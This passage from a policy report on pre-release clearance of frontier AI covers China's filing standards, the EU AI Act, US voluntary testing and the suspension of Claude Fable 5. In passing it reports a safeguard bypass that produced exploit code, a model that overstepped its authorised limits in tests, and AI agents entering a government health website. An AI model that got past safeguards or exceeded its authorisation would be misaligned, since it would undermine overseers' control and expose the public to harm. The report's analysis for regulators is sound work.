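Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces criticisms from Nathan Calvin, who sees the new version as abandoning Anthropic's commitment to stop unilaterally. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees describing the earlier policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

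Anthropic's reasoning is somewhat persuasive as a defence of a voluntary policy, but it also supports putting the decision outside the companies. Dario Amodei has since proposed that himself. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that under Amodei's proposal, government agencies or licensed third parties would test new models and regulators could block a release.

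### Release decisions in 2026

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that Amodei later said Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". thezvi agrees that the decisions Amodei cites in his company's defence, including this one, were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

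OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. According to its announcement, it planned to add paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full hacking abilities, which OpenAI had classed as Critical. This is close to "release with conditions", but OpenAI set the conditions itself.

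On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. Amodei called the training delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. Tech Trenches describes the release pause as a hold on some newer models until the filters against misuse improve. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier.

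These decisions show that companies sometimes refuse to clear their own models, even when this is to their disadvantage. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the companies are, because they see only the refusals that a company announces or a newspaper uncovers. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original training date and the new one, and alone decides when the work is finished. The blog still accepts that a delay took place, because the company mentioned it in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

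### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to successively larger groups and checks the results before each step. A typical order is the developer's staff, outside testers, selected customers, paying users and then everyone.

Rare faults show up quickly in real use. If 20,000 people each have five conversations a day with the model, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will appear about once a day, with a 95% chance of appearing at least once within three days. If the developer had started with 100 million people instead, the same fault would occur about 5,000 times a day. But the developer has to notice the fault, so the check before each stage should cover how quickly staff detected problems as well as how many they found.

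Early users also differ from later ones. Companies that OpenAI or Anthropic has vetted are unlikely to attempt a biological attack, so a month without incidents among them is good evidence about the risk of accidents but poor evidence about misuse. Limiting the number of users does little to prevent a catastrophe that one attacker could cause, so the developer should have to show that its safeguards work before giving any outside customer access.

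Staged release suits models hosted on the developer's own computers, because the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, switch off a function or withdraw the model. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, voluntary guidance from Partnership on AI, a group that includes companies and charities, advises developers to revisit its recommendations at each stage of a phased release.

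With open weights, the final stage can't be undone. Partnership on AI notes that the original developer cannot then shut down the systems that others build from the weights. A developer could still run the model as a hosted service for several months before publishing the weights, which would reveal ordinary faults but show little about what people could do after removing the safeguards. Partnership on AI recommends testing, before release, whether further training can undo a model's safety features, though for narrow models with little potential for harm it lists this as an extra beyond the minimum.

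### What should reopen a clearance

Several events can make the evidence behind a clearance out of date.

| Event | Why the old evidence falls short | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Its abilities and refusals may have changed | A short fixed set of tests, then full tests wherever scores have moved |
| The model gets new tools | It can take actions that nobody tested | Contained tests with the tools, and citation tests if it can search |
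| Someone finds a reusable jailbreak | A safeguard in the safety case has failed | Attacks on the repaired safeguard |
| The model causes a serious incident | The tests did not predict its behaviour | The part of the safety case that proved wrong |
| The clearance expires | Attackers and testers have better methods | Tests with the newest attacks, even on an unchanged model |

The hardest distinction to draw is between a minor update and one that needs fresh clearance. Partnership on AI encourages new checks when an update greatly expands what a model can do, for instance by adding video or a connection to live databases, but leaves the judgement to the developer. Requiring full clearance for every small change would lead developers to put off fixing faults, but letting them judge for themselves could allow a series of small changes to add up to a different model without fresh clearance.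 American law partly solves this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance. An AI developer could likewise describe the updates it expects to make and the tests each must pass. Developers could release urgent security fixes first and have them reviewed afterwards.

The authority should also decide in advance what happens to users while it investigates. Eslamimehr proposes attaching a signed record to each release, listing the tests, unresolved findings, access limits, monitoring, approval, expiry date and plan for restoring an earlier version. If monitoring found a problem, the developer could switch off some tools or restore the last approved version. That version would have to be ready to run, because hospitals and businesses may depend on the service. Hosted models can practically be withdrawn, as with the suspension of Claude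 Fable 5, which a later section covers. With open weights, regulators could only order websites to stop offering further copies.

### The comparison with medicines and aircraft

Supporters of clearance often compare AI with industries that need permission before they sell. Saparning points out that regulators certify aircraft and approve medicines, while hospitals can adopt AI systems with little more than the seller's assurances. Belfield compares permission to train the largest models with the approval that regulators require for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments, and notes that nuclear power plants need safety cases.

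Drug approval is a good model for the burden of proof and for staged testing. A company usually tests a new drug on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands. It has to show that the drug is safe and works, and the regulator can withdraw approval later. But the regulator approves a fixed substance for stated illnesses, and researchers can measure whether patients get better. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and its developer keeps changing it. AI developers, unlike drug companies, also have to deal with jailbreaks, in which people find ways to make the product behave differently. The comparison fits better when a chatbot has a medical purpose, because an authority could then name the patients and the outcome to measure.

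Aircraft certification deals better with updates. An authority approves the design, and the manufacturer needs further approval for major changes to it. This process can still fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing took a design with a long safety record and added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and the American regulator left much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people before authorities around the world grounded the aircraft. An AI authority could make a similar mistake if it accepted a developer's word that a new model was only a modest update.

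Critics object most strongly to how long approval takes, as one contributor to the OECD roundtable did. Mökander and colleagues' doubts about writing standards for general-purpose models are also a problem for an approval agency, which can't judge an application without criteria. These objections count heavily against a single approval covering every aspect of safety, but less against an agency that checks a few severe dangers it can define and leaves most everyday harms to narrower rules and later monitoring.

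### What delay costs

While a model is being tested, the public usually loses only its improvement over the models people already have. Suppose a new model would be worth $30 million a week more to its users than the old one. Four extra weeks of testing would cost them $120 million. If the testing had more than a 1.2% chance of preventing a $10 billion disaster, it would be worthwhile. If the worst plausible failure would cost $100 million, the testing wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were certain to prevent that failure. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely for a new kind of model, but the calculation shows why the length of a review should depend on the severity of the possible harm.

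Developers also worry about losing their lead. Amodei described six weeks as a substantial delay, according to Mathur, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A three-month review that applied to one company could wipe out its lead. If it applied to every American company, their order would stay the same, but the gap with China would shrink. If developers could train the next model while the current one was under review, the gap would shrink only once, because every later release would also be three months late. If they had to wait before each new round of training, the delays could add up.

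Regulators tend to be too slow, because approving a dangerous product brings public anger, while few people notice what they lose when a good product comes late. Developers tend to be too quick, because they earn money from an early release and other people bear much of the harm. Giving early access to those who would benefit most can reduce what people lose by waiting. For example, the people who maintain widely used software could use a model that is good at finding software flaws to repair their code before attackers get the same help.

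## Clearance rules in China, the European Union and other countries

China already has a system close to pre-release clearance. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company must show the government where its training data came from and how safely the model answers, and officials can keep the service offline until they are satisfied. The European Union makes developers prepare much of the same evidence before launch, but they don't need anyone's approval to release. For two weeks in 2024, India asked developers to get government permission before release. Australia announced a plan for mandatory safety rules in November 2026.

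### How a chatbot gets cleared in China

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. They cover services that offer AI-generated text, images, sound or video to the public in mainland China, but not research or tools that a company uses only internally. Because the rules apply to services, a developer that only publishes a model's weights for others to download seems to fall outside them.

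Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. This covers ordinary public chatbots and image generators. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the system.

In China, a company releasing a generative AI product to the public must do more than inform the government, although the procedure is called a "filing". The procedure comes from an earlier rule on recommendation algorithms, which lets companies file up to ten working days after launch. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous analysis by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that a generative AI company first makes this ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. For a public product, it then makes a much harder second filing,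 which includes its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials accounts so that they can test the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, wrote that many companies now only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan concluded that the system is closer to licensing, because regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with the model. The interviews support Sheehan's view of public chatbots, but the sample is small and rather old, and the lawyers contradicted one another on basic points, such as whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the documents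 to Beijing.

One of the lawyers pointed out that a company can't really fail, because if officials aren't satisfied, it adjusts the model and tries again. Some companies may repeat this for a long time. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how often officials send a model back, or why. A licensing authority of the kind critics fear would at least have to issue a refusal that the developer could challenge.

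Filing can also be slow. In February 2026, Beijing's city government said it had cut the average time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to gmt8press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Two months is longer than the six weeks Amodei called a substantial delay, but it covers the whole procedure, and much of that time may go on paperwork.

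### How many services have filed

The number of generative AI services filed in China has roughly quadrupled since the end of 2024. The latest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026).

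| End of | Services filed nationally |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

These figures don't show how many models or companies there are, as ABC Color points out, because a company can file several services and many products run on a model that someone else has already filed. The makers of such products only register with a local office, and 955 had done so by the end of October. Each product must show users which model it runs on and the model's filing number. This lighter procedure resembles Mökander and colleagues' proposal to audit models separately from the applications built on them, and it lets officials concentrate on fewer models.

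Providers must also update their filing when the service changes. In November, Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) included a headline that Apple's AI service had completed a filing to add tablets and laptops.

### What "safety" covers

The interim measures are vague about what a provider has to prove, so officials wrote a technical standard. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) as TC260-003 on 29 February 2024. It set out how providers should assess their services and required them to submit the results when filing. A national standard followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which has been in force since 1 November 2025.

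The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, incitement of separatism, promotion of terrorism, and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets
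- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation, invasion of privacy and danger to their health
- two failings that matter in sensitive services such as medical information and psychological counselling, namely grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones

Much of this would appear in any country's list of harms, but China also counts a chatbot's criticism of Communist Party rule as unsafe. The same officials judge both kinds of answer with the same tests. Every insider who spoke to Bit Wise expected controlling content to be the priority. *Translation Snapshot* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, also traces the standards to the leadership's worry that AI tools will produce content the Party objects to.

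The standard has a separate set of questions that the model must answer, and these have to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. A model that refuses too many of them fails, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

The list doesn't mention help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control. OpenAI and Anthropic set their thresholds for these dangers. Zhang Linghan, a law professor listed among the standard's drafters, says Chinese rules on the most advanced AI don't require regular red teaming. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, she says they mainly depend on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". China therefore controls what a chatbot may say much more strictly than what a model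 could help an attacker do.

### Proving where the data came from

Providers must be able to trace their training data, and the standard sets out what they need for each kind. The provider or outside body carrying out the assessment then draws a random sample.

| Kind of data | What the provider needs | Minimum sample |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source datasets | Compliance with the licence, or written authorisation | 10% of the datasets |
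| Data it collected itself | Records such as the time and source, and no data whose owner forbade collection | 1,000 items for the records; 100 of them for forbidden data |
| Bought data | A contract, plus the seller's commitments and evidence on source, quality and safety | 10% of the purchases |
| What users typed | A record of the user's authorisation | 10% of the data, or 1,000 items |

Every sampled item has to comply, but a corpus can pass this test and still contain forbidden data. If none of the 100 items is forbidden, the 95% upper limit on the share of forbidden data is about 3%. In a corpus of 3 billion documents, that could be almost 90 million pages whose owners had told crawlers to stay away.

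The physiotherapist's article on back pain could also pass this check. If a developer got it from an openly licensed collection, following the collection's licence would be enough, even though that licence doesn't cover her article. The standard separately forbids infringing intellectual property, but assessors mostly check whether the company has a policy, a person in charge and a channel for complaints.

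Before collecting from a website, providers must also test a random sample of its content and exclude the site if more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy". They must test again after collecting. The "illegal and unhealthy" category includes political content, so a foreign newspaper that often criticises the Chinese government might be unusable even if it had sold the provider a licence. The source rules therefore help the government control what models learn, as well as protecting the people who wrote the material.

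China's traceability rules are more demanding than the EU's public summary in one respect, because an assessor can ask for the record behind an individual document. But the provider has to publish only a summary of its models and algorithms, and the standard does not require a list of training sources.

The standard also doesn't require answers to be traceable. Providers have to use "technical measures" to reduce errors, but the assessor only checks that they have some, and doesn't measure how often the chatbot is wrong or check whether its citations support its claims. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with a visible mark and a hidden one in the file's metadata, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, but these labels only show that a machine made the content.

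### Testing a Chinese pass mark

The standard is unusual in publishing numbers for both data and answers.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, read by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
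| The model's answers, scanned by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

A model can pass the human review of 1,000 answers even if 100 of them are unacceptable. The rule of three applies only to tests with no failures, but the same reasoning gives a 95% upper limit of about 11.7% on the true failure rate, compared with 0.3% if none of the 1,000 answers had failed. A bigger sample wouldn't help much, because a model that failed 10% of 30,000 questions would still have a limit of about 10.3%. The weakness of this test is its pass mark, whereas many Western tests allow no failures but use too few prompts.

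The public should see far fewer bad answers than one in ten, because the test questions are meant to bring out the 31 risks and most users ask about other things. The 90% pass rate also applies to the model's output before filtering. The provider has to add filters, with a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords that it updates weekly.

A more serious problem is that one average covers all 31 risks. The question bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, but it needs only 20 on each of the less prominent risks, such as danger to someone's health. If the bank holds only these minimums, a random sample of 1,000 questions would include about ten on health. A model could get all of those wrong and lose only about one percentage point. Regulators elsewhere could copy the published numbers but avoid this problem by setting a separate pass mark for each serious harm and asking enough questions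 to test it.

China's pass marks are public, so they are easy to reuse. But each provider builds its own question bank and updates it at least monthly, so a 90% may be harder to reach at one company than at another. Officials reduce this problem by running their own tests, but they don't publish the results.

### Whether companies comply

GB/T 45654-2025 is formally a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number indicates, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because officials use it when deciding on filings. CSET doubts how closely companies follow it while rushing to develop new models. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek are among the organisations that drafted the standard, so its pass marks may partly reflect what their models could already achieve.

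Officials act against products that skip the filing process. A national campaign in 2025 began with unfiled models, among other targets, and by June platforms directed by the Shanghai regulator had taken down more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents, according to Mondaq. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules in the first phase of a 2026 campaign. That is over ten times the number of filed services. The total doesn't show how many of these products had avoided filing and how many broke other rules, but it suggests that clearance rules need constant enforcement after products launch.

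Chinese law is still changing. Rules for human-like AI companions came into force in July 2026, and the government's planning agency wants faster work on a general AI law. A draft revision of the main internet regulations would also require AI developers to use training data from lawful sources and to train models in line with socialist core values. An August article in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, *陸修「互聯網管理辦法」人工智慧將納入管理*, noted that the government had not yet announced the draft's adoption.

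### What the European Union requires before launch

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It regulates the model itself, so it can also cover a developer that offers only downloadable weights. Since August 2025, providers covered by the Act have had to meet four requirements.

In the European Union, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must have technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and where the data came from. The Commission's AI Office can ask to see it. The provider also needs a second set of documents for companies that build products on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law, and a public summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two sets of documents unless their model poses systemic risk.

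The technical documentation is the most important record for tracing data sources. It must describe in more detail than the public summary how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned its data. But the provider keeps it on file, and nobody has to read it before the launch.

"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

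A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. Under the safety chapter, signatories examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They then take three steps that resemble a clearance.

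The company decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote beforehand and allowing a margin for error. It has promised not to go ahead if they aren't. This is the release decision described in the previous section, and the company still makes it. The Code requires OpenAI to have a threshold for help with biological weapons, but OpenAI chooses the level.

The company also has outsiders evaluate the model. It can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Few groups can judge these risks, so the second exception could apply often.

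Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report, with the outside evaluators' reports attached, that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The AI Office should receive the report by launch day, but a company acting in good faith can send a short interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later.

The EU's AI Office doesn't have to approve or reply to a Model Report, so a company can launch the same day it sends one. A poor report creates a legal risk, but people may already be using the product. In China, a company can't release a chatbot if its file is incomplete.

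### What the Commission can do afterwards

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access through an interface or to the source code. A panel of scientists can warn it about a particular model. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores such an order or refuses access can face the same fine as for breaking the underlying duty, which for a large company is up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

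The Commission's powers are considerable, but a recall would do little about a model whose weights can be downloaded. The only time a regulator can prevent harm from such a model is just before its release, when the Commission has no decision to make.

The AI Office took the first enforcement action in August, when it made requests about training-data summaries. This was a sensible start, since anyone can see whether a company has published a summary, but it shows little about how the Commission would handle a Model Report it found unconvincing.

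The AI Act will come closer to requiring clearance for uses it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling such a system, although for most of these uses it can do the assessment itself. A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone could use it to rank applicants.

### India's two-week permission rule

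On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent an advisory to online platforms. It said that anyone offering an "under-testing" or unreliable AI model to Indian users would need explicit government permission and would have to label the model's answers as possibly wrong.

Start-up investors and founders protested that this would stop small companies from launching anything. Within days, a minister said the rule was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the labelling requirement but dropped the need for permission.

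The advisory called for permission but did not explain how to get it. It contained no tests or pass marks and set no deadline for the government's reply. Its legal force was also doubtful, since Parliament had passed no law on approving AI models. It is therefore weak evidence about how a well-prepared clearance system would fare in a democracy, but it does show that a government can lose support for such a system very quickly if it announces the requirement before the criteria.

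### Australia's plan

The Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would pass a law on the safety and security of "frontier AI", the most sophisticated models available. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish a safety framework, and adapt as the standards change. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the country's AI Safety Institute would give technical advice.

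OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and this incident helped to shape the plan. On the day of the announcement, the government also released a review that recommended considering mandatory reporting of such incidents within a fixed time. It accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations.

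So far, the plan doesn't make release conditional on passing an evaluation. A company would have to "allow" an evaluation, but the announcement doesn't specify which companies count as frontier developers, whether the evaluation happens before launch, who chooses the evaluator or what follows from a bad result. These details will decide whether Australia gets something like the EU's Model Report or a real power to hold a model back.

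The announcement doesn't mention training data sources. A government department had earlier suggested making developers disclose their training data, and Piper Alderman thinks a later announcement could still include this. A parliamentary committee reported in October that current arrangements weren't producing licensing deals for Australian content, and that AI companies saw them as a barrier to training models in the country. Any disclosure rule will probably come from that copyright dispute rather than the work on safety, although an Australian evaluator would need the same records to check whether a developer's test questions had leaked into its training data.

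## Clearance rules in the United States

No American law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model. The federal government tests some models before release under agreements that companies can leave, and three states require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. But in June 2026, the government used export law to force one of the most capable models off the market three days after its launch.

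### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, and CAISI can test in classified settings.

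CAISI therefore sees more than someone testing the public product could, but it can't make a developer act on its findings. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) considers CAISI's annual budget of $15 million too small for it to assess models systematically. Sexton works for Third Way, a centrist think tank that wants to make vetting compulsory.

President Trump added another voluntary route on 2 June 2026 with his executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the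 industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026).

Thirty days is more than outside testers usually get. But the order can't be used to create a mandatory licence or "preclearance", so a developer can skip the review or launch after a bad result. The threshold also depends only on cyber abilities, so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

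Officials showed companies the detailed framework at the White House on 4 August but decided not to publish it. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, it reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and their own staff would have limited access during the review, which would address some of the danger from internal use. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, although pre-release checks matter most for them.

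Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model on them. That reason doesn't apply to the definitions or the review steps, and without them the public can't tell what it means for a model to pass.

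On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with Trump. Each company promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. The accord has no penalties, supervising agency or government certificate, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to put the steps into law later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

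The companies met officials on 3 December and set dates, which CNA lists. By 31 December 2026, each company should have hired an external auditor, formed an internal team to monitor model safety, and announced how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

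These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise. But the auditor will check a company's controls, and the accord doesn't give anyone the job of deciding whether a particular model should go on sale. The four layers also don't cover the sources of a model's training data or the accuracy of its citations. Trump has since set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, whose report on AI's risks and opportunities is due after 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That would be around the beginning of February 2027.

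### How the government stopped Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release, and none found a universal jailbreak.

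Amazon's researchers then found a narrower way round the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's security team reported this to the White House, according to InfoQ (2026). Politico reported that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and that the company's head, Dario Amodei, resisted (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

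On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with the government on a fix. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June, the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public again the next day, 19 days after turning it off.

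It is hard to judge whether the danger justified the order, because most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, including GPT-5.5 and its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. It also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the officials who tested the model and those who stopped it reached different conclusions. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter followed an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

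Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best case for the government. If officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, it was cautious to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This makes sense when the harm could be severe and hard to undo, but it is less convincing here because Anthropic had already found, on the day of the order, that GPT-5.5 could do what the report described. If that comparison was sound, stopping Fable alone would have protected very little.

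### A veto without a procedure

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. According to Lawfare, these letters take effect immediately, with no public consultation. Kessler told the committee that they don't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allowed the department's letter. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export. But Fable's users send questions and receive answers, and never see the model's weights or code. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department cited a regulation about military intelligence users from a set of countries that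 includes Russia and China, but applied the letter to foreigners from all countries.

The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, so access gives away some of the technology. This reply is weak, according to the essay, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as an export of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the program. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

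Whatever a court might have decided, other developers have learned what can happen. Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the June order. That puts considerable pressure on developers to take part in the voluntary review. The government has something close to a veto, but a developer can't find out in advance what would trigger it, how long it would last or what evidence would end it.

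Export law is also poorly suited to keeping dangerous models from the public. It restricts foreigners' access, so a company that could verify nationality could keep offering a dangerous model to Americans. It would do little about weights people had already downloaded. Because the government published no reasons, nobody could rule out other motives. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated a similar report about GPT-5.5 in the same way.

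A proper procedure would need a rule on when a new jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

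Amazon's technique shows why a regulator would have to decide how to weigh the answers. By Anthropic's account, it would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same. It might score high on the third and fourth, since Anthropic describes it as essentially asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. A regulator that averaged the four scores could withdraw a model over a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new. It would be better to let the score on the first question limit the total.

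### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of the most capable models. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the three states' rules in October.

| Law | Signed | Before or at release | Afterwards | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model's severe risks | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | None required; the developer reports how far outsiders took part |
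| New York's RAISE Act | 19 December 2025, amended in March 2026 | Largely the same as California | Report serious incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Publish a safety framework | Report serious incidents | Independent audit of safety practices |

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, the same as Anthropic's draft federal bill.

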